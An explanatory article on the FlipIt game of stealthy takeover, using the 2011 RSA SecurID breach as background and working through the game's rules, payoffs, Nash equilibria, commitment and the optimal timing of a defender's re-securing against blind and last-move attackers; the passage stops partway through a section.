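# The FlipIt game: timing the defence of a system against stealthy takeover and zero-day exploits

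## What kind of attack does FlipIt model, and how is the game played?

FlipIt is a two-player game about computer security. A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a secret key, a single computer or a whole company network. Either player can seize the resource at any moment by paying a fixed cost, and the other player does not notice. Each wants to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible without spending too much on seizing it. The defender must decide how often to reinstall the machine, change the password or replace the key without knowing whether anyone has broken in.

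The cryptographer Ronald Rivest (2011) first presented the game publicly in *Illegitimi non carborundum*, a lecture at the CRYPTO conference in August, five months after intruders broke into the security company RSA. He had developed the game with Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels and Alina Oprea of RSA Laboratories, the company's research arm. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) published the full analysis in *FlipIt*.

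### Zero-day exploits and the breach of RSA

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider make a program do things its makers never intended. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, and a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of it an exploit. A patch is a correction that the software's maker releases to fix the vulnerability. Once a user installs it, exploits for that vulnerability stop working on their machine.

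A zero-day exploit is one that an attacker uses while no patch is available. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *zero day attack* in its glossary as one that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google's threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), counts any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Google's definition suits FlipIt better, since a flaw that the maker knows about but has not fixed leaves the defender just as exposed. The analysts tracked 90 of these vulnerabilities in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023, counting only those that were detected and disclosed.

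The attack on RSA began with a zero-day exploit. RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that generate a changing code that users type in alongside a password. In *How We Found the File That Was Used to Hack RSA*, Mikko (2011), an analyst at the security company F-Secure, reconstructed the break-in from the original e-mail. On 3 March 2011 the attackers wrote to an employee of EMC, RSA's parent company, with copies to three others, under the subject "2011 Recruitment plan". They attached a spreadsheet containing a Flash object. When someone opened the file, the object used a flaw in Adobe's Flash software to install a backdoor, a hidden program that gave the attackers full remote access to the computer and to every network drive its user could reach. From there they got to the SecurID data. RSA could not have prevented this by patching, because no patch existed yet. According to eWeek's *RSA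 Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*, Adobe patched the flaw a few days after RSA notified its customers of the breach. RSA sent that notice on 17 March.

In its open letter to those customers, RSA put the attack "in the category of an Advanced Persistent Threat". The phrase describes the attacker more than the method. NIST's *advanced persistent threat* defines it as an adversary with great skill and resources who establishes footholds in an organisation's systems, pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period, and adapts to the defender's efforts to resist.

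Accounts of what the thieves did next conflict. Mikko repeated what he called the current theory, that they had wanted military secrets all along and used the SecurID data to break into defence contractors. Coviello (2011), RSA's executive chairman, said in *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives that RSA knew of only one later attack that involved its stolen information, and that the target had reported the attack as unsuccessful. He had good reason to prefer that version, but it at least rests on a report from the target. SecureIDNews' *RSA answers questions regarding security breach* (2011) identifies the target as Lockheed Martin. In June, after that attack, RSA offered to replace many customers' tokens.

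In FlipIt's terms, the break-in was an attacker's move and the replacement of the tokens was a defender's move. Between the two, from March until June at the earliest, the thieves could use the data however they were able. RSA was unusual because its staff caught the intrusion in progress, though only after the data had left. Coviello cited a Verizon report in which 86 percent of victims had learned of their breach from someone else, such as the police or a customer. FlipIt models this usual case, in which the victim does not see the attacker.

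### Why the authors gave up on secret keys

Cryptographers normally assume that certain keys stay secret, then prove what an adversary without them cannot do. Rivest compared this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. People work hard to generate good keys and distribute them properly, then wait for the attack, assuming that no adversary can get past this defence.

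Earlier researchers had weakened the assumption. In secret sharing, for example, the owner splits a key among several holders, so that a thief must steal from more than one of them. Leakage-resilient cryptography tolerates an adversary who continually learns some part of the secrets. Rivest granted that a few schemes went further, but thought that most of this work "just moves the line in the digital sand a bit", because it still assumes the adversary cannot steal everything at once. He cited Abraham Lincoln's riddle, in which a dog still has four legs even if you call its tail a leg, to argue that calling a string of bits a secret key does not make it secret and mostly tells the adversary what is worth stealing.

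Van Dijk and colleagues assume that the attacker repeatedly compromises the system completely, learning its entire state, keys included, because attackers keep finding new ways in. Practitioners had reached a similar conclusion. Van Dijk and colleagues quote the head of the information assurance directorate at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, as saying that the agency assumes intruders have already compromised parts of its own systems. Coviello told Congress that organisations "need to assume compromise is probable if not inevitable", because nobody can stop every employee from opening the wrong attachment.

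If no barrier holds permanently, the defender can only take the system back after it is compromised, and do so often enough. Assuming complete compromise also simplifies the game, because the resource always belongs wholly to one player or the other, so the game cannot represent a partly compromised network. Van Dijk and colleagues accept this simplification for a first model. For a large organisation, they treat all the sensitive systems as one resource, with a thorough breach as the attacker's move and a system-wide clean-up as the defender's. They suggest that a more realistic model would treat each stage of the intrusion as a separate game. They also limit this approach to attackers who want lasting control, which excludes someone who only needs to get in once and copy a file.

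### The rules

The defender is player 0 and the attacker is player 1. The game starts at time 0 with a move by the defender, who takes control of the resource, and it continues forever. Time is continuous, and either player may move at any instant, as long as neither makes infinitely many moves in a finite time. A move gives the player control of the resource, regardless of who held it before, until the other player moves.

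If both players move at the same time, the moves cancel and the resource stays with whoever held it. This rule was chosen because it favours neither side. It rarely matters in continuous time, where players who randomise their timing collide with probability zero, but ties could be common if all moves fall on whole days or hours.

Neither player sees the other's moves. Van Dijk and colleagues picture each player at a control panel with one button and one light. Pressing the button takes control of the resource, and the light flashes if the opponent had control just before. If the player already had control, the light stays dark and the money spent on the press is wasted. Players can't check who has control without paying for a press. Rivest called a successful move a flip and a wasted one a flop, and pointed out that flops are unavoidable because a player becomes less certain who controls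 the resource as time passes since their last move.

What counts as a move depends on the resource:

- **A computer.** The attacker gets in through a software flaw or with stolen login details; the defender reinstalls the software.
- **A password.** The attacker cracks it or buys it on an underground forum; the defender resets it.
- **A virtual machine**, that is, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The defender restores it from a clean copy, which costs far less than rebuilding a physical machine.
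- **A cloud storage contract.** Here the customer is the defender and the provider the attacker. The provider moves by quietly shifting files to slower storage than the contract promises, and the customer moves by running an audit that forces them back.

Every move in the basic game succeeds immediately, although van Dijk and colleagues also sketch a version in which the defender chooses between a cheap patch and a costly reinstallation.

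### Control share, cost and benefit

Each move costs player *i* an amount k*i*, measured in time in control, and the two players' costs may be very different. Suppose reinstalling a server costs a company $500 in labour and lost work, and every hour with an intruder on the server costs it $100. Then the company's move cost k0 is 5 hours, and a reinstallation is worthwhile only if it wins back more than 5 hours of control.

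Write G*i*(t) for the total time that player *i* has held the resource up to time t, and n*i*(t) for the number of moves that player has made. Four quantities follow:

- the control share, γ*i*(t) = G*i*(t) / t
- the rate of play, α*i*(t) = n*i*(t) / t
- the net score, B*i*(t) = G*i*(t) − k*i* · n*i*(t)
- the benefit, β*i*(t) = B*i*(t) / t = γ*i*(t) − k*i* · α*i*(t)

In a short example game, the defender moves at times 0 and 6, the attacker moves at times 2 and 9, play stops at time 12, and every move costs 1.

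| Period | Who holds the resource | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Defender | 2 |
| 2 to 6 | Attacker | 4 |
| 6 to 9 | Defender | 3 |
| 9 to 12 | Attacker | 3 |

The defender holds the resource for 5 units and the attacker for 7. Each moved twice, and each move deducts 1 unit, so the net scores are 3 and 5. Dividing by the 12 units of play gives control shares of 5/12 and 7/12, a rate of play of 1/6 for both, and benefits of 1/4 and 5/12.

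The score depends heavily on timing. If the defender had made the second move at time 3 instead of time 6, the same two moves would have brought 8 units of control and a score of 6. A third move at time 1, before the attacker had done anything, would have been a flop and lowered the score from 3 to 2. But the defender could not have known which of these times was best.

The real game never ends, so van Dijk and colleagues define a player's benefit β*i* as the long-run value of β*i*(t). Since that average might keep fluctuating, they take its lower limit, and if players time their moves randomly, they take the expected value. They chose not to use discounting, the usual practice of giving less weight to later gains, because the plain average is easier to work with.

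The two control shares always add up to 1, but the two benefits add up to 1 − k0·α0 − k1·α1, so every move by either side reduces the total benefit. Unlike in chess or poker, one player's loss therefore need not equal the other's gain, and both players can be worse off because both move often.

### What a player may know

A strategy in FlipIt is a rule for how long to wait before the next move, given whatever the player has learned so far. What a player can learn limits how good the rule can be, so van Dijk and colleagues classify the variants of the game by the information players receive. The last column of the table shows the short game above from the attacker's side.

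| Information | What the player learns | What the attacker would know at time 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None (non-adaptive play) | Nothing | Only its own moves |
| Rate of play | The opponent's average rate, before the game starts | That the defender moves once every 6 units on average |
| Knowledge of strategy | The probabilities by which the opponent picks its intervals, before the game starts, but not the intervals that come up | The defender's rule, without the actual times |
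| Last move | On each move, the exact time of the opponent's latest move | That the defender moved at time 6 |
| Full history | On each move, every earlier move by both players | That the defender moved at times 0 and 6 |

The flashing light gives more feedback than "none" but less than "last move". It would tell the attacker at time 9 that the defender had moved since time 2, but not when. The sources disagree on which variant is the basic one. In Rivest's lecture, every move revealed all the earlier ones, whereas the default in the published paper is no feedback.

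In practice, the attacker is often better informed than the defender. Someone who has stolen a password can check whether the owner has reset it by trying to log in, but the owner doesn't learn from resetting it whether anyone had stolen it. Similarly, a thief with the key to confidential messages can read them without leaving a trace and notices at once when the key changes. A stolen key for signing documents is riskier to use, because an unfamiliar document with a valid signature may reveal the theft.

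If the defender draws every interval between moves independently from one fixed distribution, an attacker who knows the full history of moves can do no better than one who knows only when the defender last moved, because earlier moves don't help predict the next one. An attacker who learns the time of the defender's last move each time it moves also doesn't need to know the defender's rate in advance, since it can work the rate out during play.

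### Equilibrium, dominance and commitment

Van Dijk and colleagues compare strategies using standard ideas from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy is strongly dominant if it gives its player a higher benefit than any other available strategy, whatever the opponent does. It is weakly dominant if it never does worse than another and sometimes does better.

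One of Rivest's slides can serve as an example. Both move costs are 1, both players move at regular intervals, and each may choose only between a slow rate of 0.1 and a fast rate of 0.2. If both choose the same rate, each holds the resource half the time on average, which gives a benefit of 0.40 each when both are slow and 0.30 each when both are fast. If only one is fast, the slow player gets a move into every second interval between the fast player's moves, and then keeps the resource for half of that interval on average. That comes to a quarter of the time. The fast player's benefit is then 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, and the slow player's is 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. (The slide prints −0.10 for the slow player, apparently by mistake, but the argument is the same with either number.)

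Fast play is strongly dominant for both players, because it earns 0.55 rather than 0.40 against a slow opponent and 0.30 rather than 0.15 against a fast one. Both playing fast is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both would be better off playing slow. With equal costs and a free choice of rates, the players keep speeding up until neither has any benefit left.

With commitment, the defender first fixes a rate of play and lets the attacker know it, and the attacker then picks the best response. A company does something similar when it publishes a rule about how often its staff must change their passwords. Commitment can help the defender, because an attacker who knows that the defender will move very often may decide that attacking is not worth the cost. However, moving that often only benefits the defender if its own moves have a low cost.

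### How FlipIt differs from a repeated game

Rivest's example has the form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off. Game theorists often study it as a repeated game, which the same two people play over and over. FlipIt also continues indefinitely between the same two opponents, but van Dijk and colleagues list several reasons why the usual theory of repeated games does not apply directly.

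In FlipIt, players can move at any time and do not know when their opponent has moved, whereas in a repeated game every player acts in every round. Each round of a repeated game also starts afresh, while in FlipIt control of the resource carries over from one moment to the next, without either player seeing who has it. In the short game above, the attacker moved once, at time 2, and kept control until time 6 because the defender did nothing in between. Unlike FlipIt, most earlier network security games assumed that players know the full state of play and move in step with each other, according to a survey by Roy and colleagues that Van Dijk and colleagues cite.

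The game again resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma when both players receive feedback and react to it. They can then reward and punish each other, for instance by each moving slowly as long as the other does. Van Dijk and colleagues called this the most challenging version of the game and left it open. Their results all concern a defender who draws the intervals between moves from a fixed distribution and does not react to the attacker.

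## How often should the defender re-secure when neither side can see the other?

The simplest plan for a defender who gets no feedback is to re-secure at regular intervals, as many organisations already do. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* (2023) cites Microsoft's "Patch Tuesday", the fixed day each month when it releases patches, and rules for replacing keys on a schedule. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a study of insiders in FlipIt, uses the game between two periodic players as its base model because that game captures regular checks and persistent attacks and has simple benefit formulas.

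A predictable schedule is useless to the defender because the attacker could strike right after each of the defender's moves. In the periodic game, each player therefore makes its first move at a random time within its first period and then moves at equal intervals. The players know each other's move costs but not each other's starting times.

### How two fixed rates divide the time

Suppose the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, so that the defender's period δ0 is no longer than the attacker's period δ1. The attacker then moves at most once between two defender moves. The chance that an attacker's move falls into any given interval is δ0/δ1, which equals α1/α0. When one does, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so the attacker holds the resource for half of the interval on average. The attacker's control share is therefore α1/(2·α0), and the benefits are:

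- β0 = 1 − α1/(2·α0) − k0·α0
- β1 = α1/(2·α0) − k1·α1

If the attacker is the faster player, the same argument gives the defender a control share of α0/(2·α1), and the benefits become:

- β0 = α0/(2·α1) − k0·α0
- β1 = 1 − α0/(2·α1) − k1·α1

For example, a defender might re-secure a system every 3 days while an attacker breaks in every 4.5 days. Two thirds of the defender's intervals then contain a break-in, and each break-in gives the attacker 1.5 days of control on average, so the attacker holds the system for one third of the time.

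These figures are averages over the random starting times, and a single game can turn out quite differently. The two schedules in the example repeat together every 9 days, so an attacker who happens to start at a good moment keeps that advantage forever. Depending on the starting times, the attacker's share of control can be anything from 1/6 to 1/2. If both players have the same period, one might always move just after the other and hold the resource almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that a player draw a new random starting time at its 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th moves, and so on. These redraws become rare enough to leave the rate of play unchanged, but there are enough of them that every game approaches the average benefits.

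### The defender's best response

Suppose the defender knows the attacker's rate α1 and wants to find the rate α0 that gives the highest benefit.

When the defender is the slower player, the attacker has always moved since the defender's last move, so none of the defender's moves is a flop. Each one costs k0 and wins an average of 1/(2·α1) of control time, which is half the attacker's period. The gain equals the cost when α1 is 1/(2·k0). If α1 is lower, the defender should move at least as often as the attacker. If α1 is higher, each move costs more than it gains, and the defender does best not to move at all.

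Once the defender is faster than the attacker, some of its moves are flops. Extra moves bring in less and less control, but each still costs k0. The benefit 1 − α1/(2·α0) − k0·α0 rises with α0 as long as its derivative, α1/(2·α0²) − k0, is positive. The derivative reaches zero at α0 = √(α1/(2·k0)). This rate is above the attacker's exactly when α1 is below 1/(2·k0), so the defender's best response is as follows:

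- If α1 is below 1/(2·k0), move at the rate √(α1/(2·k0)).
- If α1 equals 1/(2·k0), any rate from 0 to α1 is equally good, and the benefit is 0.
- If α1 is above 1/(2·k0), do not move.

The defender's best rate grows with the square root of the attacker's, so an attacker who moves four times as often calls for a defender who moves only twice as often. At this best rate, the defender's move costs equal its losses from the attacker's time in control. Each is √(k0·α1/2), which leaves a benefit of 1 − √(2·k0·α1). The benefit shrinks as the attacker speeds up, and when it reaches zero, the defender gives up and its rate drops from 1/(2·k0) to zero.

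Suppose a move costs the defender 1 day and the attacker breaks in every 4.5 days (a rate of 2/9). The defender's best rate is then √(1/9) = 1/3, or once every 3 days, for a benefit of 0.33. Re-securing every 4 days would give 0.31, and every 2 days 0.28. Small errors in the schedule therefore reduce the benefit only slightly, provided the attacker doesn't react to them.

### Why the player with the dearer moves gains nothing

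In a Nash equilibrium, each player's rate must be a best response to the other's. Suppose the attacker moves, but more slowly than the defender. If the defender's rate is α0, each of the attacker's moves gains 1/(2·α0) on average and costs k1. If the gain were larger than the cost, the attacker would move faster, and if it were smaller, the attacker would stop. The attacker therefore stays at an intermediate rate only if the two are equal, which fixes the defender's rate at 1/(2·k1) and the attacker's benefit at 0.

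The defender must also be content with the rate 1/(2·k1). By the square-root formula, this requires √(α1/(2·k0)) = 1/(2·k1), so the attacker's rate must be k0/(2·k1²). This rate is lower than the defender's only if k0 is smaller than k1. In other words, the attacker can be the slower player only if its moves are the dearer ones. The same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged, and van Dijk and colleagues' first theorem lists the resulting three cases:

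| Move costs | Defender's rate α0 | Attacker's rate α1 | Defender's benefit β0 | Attacker's benefit β1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0 < k1 | 1/(2·k1) | k0/(2·k1²) | 1 − k0/k1 | 0 |
| k0 = k1 | 1/(2·k0) | 1/(2·k0) | 0 | 0 |
| k0 > k1 | k1/(2·k0²) | 1/(2·k0) | 0 | 1 − k1/k0 |

If k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5, the defender's rate is 1/3 and the attacker's is 2/9, which are the schedules of 3 and 4.5 days from above. The defender holds the resource for 2/3 of the time and spends 1/3 on moves, so its benefit is 1/3. The attacker holds it for 1/3 of the time and spends 1.5 · 2/9 = 1/3 on moves, so its benefit is 0 even though it still does damage.

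In the earlier server example, a reinstallation costs $500 and an intruder costs $100 an hour, so k0 is 5 hours. If a break-in costs the attacker the equivalent of 7.5 hours of control, the company should reinstall the server every 15 hours. The intruder then controls the server for an average of 5 of those 15 hours, so the company loses $500 to the intruder and spends $500 on the reinstallation. Abandoning the server to the intruder would cost the company $1,500 over the same period.

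If the defender's moves cost more than the attacker's, its benefit is 0, the same as if it had abandoned the resource. For example, if a move costs the defender k0 = 2 and the attacker k1 = 1, the defender moves once every 8 units of time and holds the resource for a quarter of the time. Its moves then cost 1/4 per unit of time on average, which cancels the gain from holding the resource.

With the defender at 1/3, the attacker in the example gets a benefit of 0 from any rate between 0 and 1/3, so it has no incentive to choose its equilibrium rate of 2/9 over the others. But if it chose another rate, the defender would want to change its rate too. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* explains that the attacker is indifferent because every move by the slower player succeeds, however many it makes. In a real conflict the model's assumptions would never hold exactly,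 but the paper argues that small departures from them change the slower player's incentives only slightly.

Players who took turns adjusting to each other would not arrive at the equilibrium. Suppose the attacker starts at a rate of 0.01. The defender's best response is 0.07, and the attacker's best response to that is 0.15. The defender then moves to 0.28, the attacker to 0.30 and the defender to 0.39, at which point the attacker does best to give up. The defender then has no reason to keep moving, and once it slows down, attacking becomes worthwhile again. At the equilibrium, neither player gains by changing its rate alone, but real opponents may not settle there.

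### The rate at which a blind attacker gives up

In the example, the attacker gave up when the defender's rate rose above 1/3. The threshold follows from the gain per move. If the defender moves at equal intervals of length δ0, an attacker who can't see the schedule wins δ0/2 per move on average, and less if it moves twice within the same interval. When δ0/2 is below k1, every attack costs more than it brings in. The drop-out rate is therefore

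α0 = 1/(2·k1).

Van Dijk and colleagues show that above this rate, not playing is the strongly dominant strategy for any attacker that gets no feedback, whether or not it moves periodically. A last-move attacker is harder to drive away, because it can time its moves to follow the defender's.

The drop-out rate does not depend on the defender's own cost, which only determines whether moving that fast is worthwhile. Once the attacker has left, the defender holds the resource all the time and its moves cost k0/(2·k1) per unit of time, so its benefit is just under 1 − k0/(2·k1). This is positive when the defender's moves cost less than twice as much as the attacker's.

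The attacker's cost k1 is measured relative to what control is worth to the attacker, so the defender can raise k1 by reducing that value, without making break-ins harder. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* suggests storing sensitive data no longer than necessary, which makes a break-in less valuable. If control became worth half as much to the attacker in the example, k1 would double from 1.5 to 3, and the defender could keep the attacker out by re-securing slightly more often than every 6 days, rather than every 3.

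However, driving the attacker out is not a Nash equilibrium. Once the attacker has left, all the defender's moves are flops, so the defender would do better to stop, and the attacker would then return. The defender can keep the attacker out only if the attacker believes the defender will keep moving even while already in control.

### Committing to a rate in advance

Commitment solves this problem by binding the defender to the rate it has announced. Van Dijk and colleagues' fifth theorem gives the best rate to announce, which the defender finds by comparing two options.

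One option is to tolerate the attacker. If the defender announces a rate α0 below 1/(2·k1), the attacker responds with the faster rate √(α0/(2·k1)). The defender then controls the system for a fraction √(k1·α0/2) of the time, and its benefit is √(k1·α0/2) − k0·α0. This is largest at α0 = k1/(8·k0²), where the attacker responds with 1/(4·k0) and the defender's benefit is k1/(8·k0).

The alternative is to announce a rate just above 1/(2·k1), so that the attacker drops out and the defender gets nearly 1 − k0/(2·k1). The two options are equally good when k1² − 8·k0·k1 + 4·k0² = 0, which gives the threshold

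k1 = (4 − √12)·k0 ≈ 0.54·k0.

The defender should tolerate the attacker if the attacker's moves cost less than 0.54 times as much as the defender's, and drive it out if they cost more. Commitment helps the defender whatever the two costs are. Even when the defender tolerates the attacker, its benefit is k1/(8·k0), compared with zero in equilibrium.

| k1/k0 | Defender's benefit in equilibrium | Defender's benefit with commitment | Attacker's response to the commitment |
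|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | Keeps attacking |
| 0.8 | 0 | nearly 0.38 | Drops out |
| 1 | 0 | nearly 0.50 | Drops out |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | nearly 0.67 | Drops out |
| 4 | 0.75 | nearly 0.88 | Drops out |

With k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5, the defender's equilibrium rate is 1/3, exactly the drop-out rate. If the defender announces a rate just above 1/3, it moves barely more often, but the attacker, who held the resource for a third of the time, drops out. The defender's benefit rises from 1/3 to nearly 2/3.

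The defender's commitment can also help the attacker. When k1/k0 is 0.4, the attacker's benefit rises from 0.6 in equilibrium to 0.8, because the defender announces that it will move less often and both sides save on moves.

The defender needs to know k1 to find the right rate, and a wrong estimate can remove most of the expected benefit. Suppose that a defender with k0 = 1 believes k1 to be 1.5 and announces a rate of 0.34, expecting a benefit of 0.66. If the attacker's moves actually cost only 1, the drop-out rate is 0.5, so the attacker stays and responds with a rate of 0.41. The defender then holds the resource for 41 percent of the time and has a benefit of only 0.07. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) criticises FlipIt more generally for relying on detailed prior knowledge about the attacker, and proposes that defenders learn their timing from experience.

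### Why regular intervals beat irregular ones

So far both players have moved periodically. If the attacker is blind, the defender would do worse by drawing its intervals at random, even though that may seem safer against an opponent who is trying to guess them. Van Dijk and colleagues prove in their fourth theorem that the periodic strategy strongly dominates all other renewal strategies with the same rate of play. It has the same move costs but gives its player more control, whichever renewal or periodic strategy the opponent uses.

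The reason is easiest to see with an attacker who moves only rarely. Each of its moves falls at a random moment in the defender's schedule and gives it control until the defender next moves. Its gain per move is therefore the average time from a random moment to the next defender move. A random moment is more likely to fall into a long interval than a short one, in proportion to the interval's length, and on average half of that interval is still to come. If X is the length of an interval, the attacker's average gain per move is

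E[X²]/(2·E[X]),

where E stands for the average. Since E[X²] is the square of the average interval plus the variance, this equals half the average interval plus the variance divided by twice the average interval. For a given rate of play, the average interval is fixed, so the attacker's gain is smallest when the variance is zero, which means that all the intervals are equal.

The table compares three defenders who each move once every 3 days on average, at a cost of 1 day per move. The control shares and benefits are for an attacker who moves every 4.5 days.

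| Defender's intervals | Average time from a random moment to the next move | Defender's control share | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 days | 1.5 days | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Any length from 0 to 6 days, all equally likely | 2 days | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Exponentially distributed, 3 days on average | 3 days | 0.48 | 0.15 |

An attacker whose moves each cost the equivalent of 1.5 days of control only breaks even against a defender who moves every 3 days. If the defender's intervals were instead exponentially distributed with the same 3-day mean, an attacker who moves rarely would gain an average of 3 days of control per move, twice the cost. To drive out this attacker, the exponential defender would have to move at an average rate of 1/k1, where k1 is the attacker's cost per move. This means moving every 1.5 days on average, twice the rate needed with periodic moves.

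The full proof covers attackers who move at any rate. At a given moment, the defender has control if its latest move is more recent than the attacker's, so it wants to keep the time since its latest move short as much of the time as possible. The probability density of that time, the curve that shows how likely each value is, starts at α0, the defender's rate of play. The curve can never rise, because any interval between moves that lasts 5 days must first last 4, and the area under it must be 1. The best curve under these limits stays at α0 until the time 1/α0 and then falls to zero, which is the curve for periodic play. The argument holds for any renewal or periodic strategy the attacker plays, even if the players know each other's rates.

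The theorem also means that both players can ignore every renewal strategy except the periodic ones, so the equilibria in the table of three cases remain equilibria when the players may choose any renewal strategy.

In the same paper, Van Dijk and colleagues write that in their simulations exponential play earns the defender more than periodic play if the attacker knows the defender's strategy and k1 is less than twice k0. The fourth theorem doesn't rule this out, because an informed attacker may respond differently to the two strategies, but their own results don't support it. With k1/k0 = 1.5, they report a benefit of 0.33 for the best exponential defender, whereas their theorem on commitment gives a periodic defender nearly 0.67. The remark would be correct if the periodic defender tolerated the attacker, which gives the defender a benefit of 0.19, so the comparison may have left out the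 option of driving the attacker away.

### Schedules that the proof leaves out

A blind player isn't limited to equal intervals or to intervals drawn independently from one distribution. A defender could alternate short and long intervals, or move less and less often over time. Van Dijk and colleagues restricted their proof to renewal and periodic strategies. In their February 2012 preprint, they said they had analysed more general defences and would present the results in follow-up work, but the published version lists the general game between two blind players as an open problem.

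No later paper appears to have settled it, though two come close in a variant where the attacker sees the defender's moves and needs time to complete an attack. Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013), in *Mitigating Covert Compromises*, argued that a blind defender can restrict itself to renewal strategies because it has the same information after every move. They proved that, among these strategies, periodic play is the only best response to the attackers they considered, unless the defender does better not to move at all. Their argument for the restriction is not quite a proof, since even a blind defender knows how many moves it has made and could base its timing on that number. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, avoided this problem in their version of the game by comparing all strategies that a blind defender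 could use. They found that periodic play is a best response whenever the attacker draws its waiting times independently from one distribution.

Similar reasoning works in the original game if the attacker moves periodically from a random starting time. After each of the defender's moves, the chance that the defender still has control can only fall or stay the same as time passes. The last hour of a long interval is therefore worth no more to the defender than an extra hour added to a short one. Shortening long intervals and lengthening short ones never reduces the defender's control share and leaves its costs unchanged, so equal intervals are at least as good as any other pattern. The same holds for the attacker, so the equilibria in the table remain equilibria even if both players may use any schedule.

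However, periodic play is no longer dominant, because no single schedule is best against every attacker. Against an attacker who breaks in at noon every day, a defender who re-secures at 12:01 keeps control almost all the time, while one who picks a random hour keeps it for only half the time on average. If the attacker instead breaks in at 12:02, the defender who re-secures at 12:01 keeps control for only one minute a day. It remains open whether the general game has other equilibria and which schedules a rational player could safely discard.

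Other researchers have widened the set of strategies without addressing this question. Rossides's *Extending the analysis of the FlipIt game*, a 2013 master's thesis that Rivest supervised, analysed a biperiodic defence, which is still a renewal strategy. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing* (Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) studied players who move less often as time goes on, but in a game with exponential discounting, where the resource loses value at a constant rate and moving less often over time makes sense.

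According to *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, discounting can also undermine the result for renewal strategies, depending on how steeply the players discount the future. If they discount slowly enough that the resource's total value over all time is still infinite, their benefits are the same as without discounting, and all of van Dijk and colleagues' results hold. If the total value is finite, as with exponential discounting, the start of the game matters, and the defender starts in control. The defender can then sometimes beat every periodic strategy with a nearly periodic one that is less likely to move early on, when the defender probably still has control.

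Steep discounting also allows an equilibrium in which neither player ever moves, if attacks are expensive enough. The original game has no such equilibrium, since a resource that nobody defends would always be worth attacking once. The paper counts this in favour of steep discounting, because most attackers never attack most real systems.

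## What should the defender do when the attacker can tell when the system was last cleaned?

Regular intervals work best against an attacker who cannot tell when the defender moves. But an intruder using a stolen password learns of a reset when a login fails, and some intruders can find out exactly when the defender last moved. Oakley and Oprea (2019) note in *QFlip* that an intruder may be able to learn from an organisation's own logs when staff last cleaned a machine or changed a key.

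Van Dijk and colleagues model this intruder as a last-move attacker, which learns when the defender last moved only by making a move of its own, and each move lowers its payoff. The defender still cannot see the attacker's moves and still draws the intervals between its own moves from a fixed distribution.

### Why a regular schedule fails

Suppose again that a move costs the defender 1 day of control and the attacker 1.5 days, and that the defender re-secures the system every 3 days. A blind attacker can at best break even against this schedule. A last-move attacker who knows the period can predict every later clean-up once it learns the time of the latest one. From then on it breaks in right after each clean-up and holds the system almost all the time, for a benefit of 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. The defender has almost no control but still bears the cost of its moves, so its benefit is −1/3, which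 is worse than abandoning the system.

A well-timed break-in wins the whole interval, while a blind one wins half of it on average. The last-move attacker therefore gives up only when the defender's interval is shorter than k1. Its drop-out rate is

α0 = 1/k1,

twice the rate that drives out a blind attacker. In the example, the defender must re-secure more often than every 1.5 days. Its benefit is then just under 1 − k0/k1 = 1/3, compared with nearly 2/3 against a blind attacker. If the defender's moves cost as much as the attacker's or more, no regular schedule brings it a positive benefit.

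### Intervals that give nothing away

The defender can make the attacker's knowledge useless by drawing the time between its moves from an exponential distribution. The defender then has the same chance of moving in the next hour, no matter how long ago it last moved. It could come close to this by rolling a die every hour and re-securing the system whenever a six comes up.

Suppose the attacker moves and learns that the defender last moved *y* days ago. The probability density of the defender's next move coming *x* days from now is

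α0·e^(−α0·(x+y)) / e^(−α0·y) = α0·e^(−α0·x).

Because *y* has dropped out, the attacker faces the same situation after every move, so if one waiting time is best now, it will be best next time too. Van Dijk and colleagues show in their sixth theorem that the attacker's strongly dominant strategy is therefore either to move periodically or not to play at all. An attacker who can read the exact time of the last clean-up does no better than one who only knows how often clean-ups happen on average.

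If the attacker moves at intervals of δ1, it holds the resource after each move until the defender's next move or the end of the interval, whichever comes first. That lasts (1 − e^(−α0·δ1))/α0 on average, so the benefits are:

- β0 = 1 − (1 − e^(−α0·δ1))/(α0·δ1) − k0·α0
- β1 = (1 − e^(−α0·δ1))/(α0·δ1) − k1/δ1

The attacker's best period follows from setting the derivative of β1 to zero. According to the seventh theorem, it is the only solution of

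e^(−α0·δ1)·(1 + α0·δ1) = 1 − k1·α0,

provided that α0 is below 1/k1. At a higher rate the attacker does best to stay away, because even a move that succeeds wins only 1/α0 of control on average, and that no longer covers its cost.

The chance that the attacker still has control a time δ1 after its last move is e^(−α0·δ1). This equation means that at the best period, the chance equals the attacker's average benefit. The attacker should wait while the chance is higher than that benefit and move once it is lower.

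If the defender in the example re-secures at exponentially distributed intervals averaging 3 days, the attacker does best by moving about every 5 days. The attacker then holds the system 48 percent of the time and gets a benefit of 0.19. The defender's benefit is 0.18, up from −0.33 when it re-secures exactly every 3 days.

### The best average rate for random intervals

An attacker who sees the defender's moves can estimate the defender's rate, so the defender should choose that rate knowing that the attacker will respond to it. As when committing to a rate against a blind attacker, the defender can either drive the attacker out or tolerate it.

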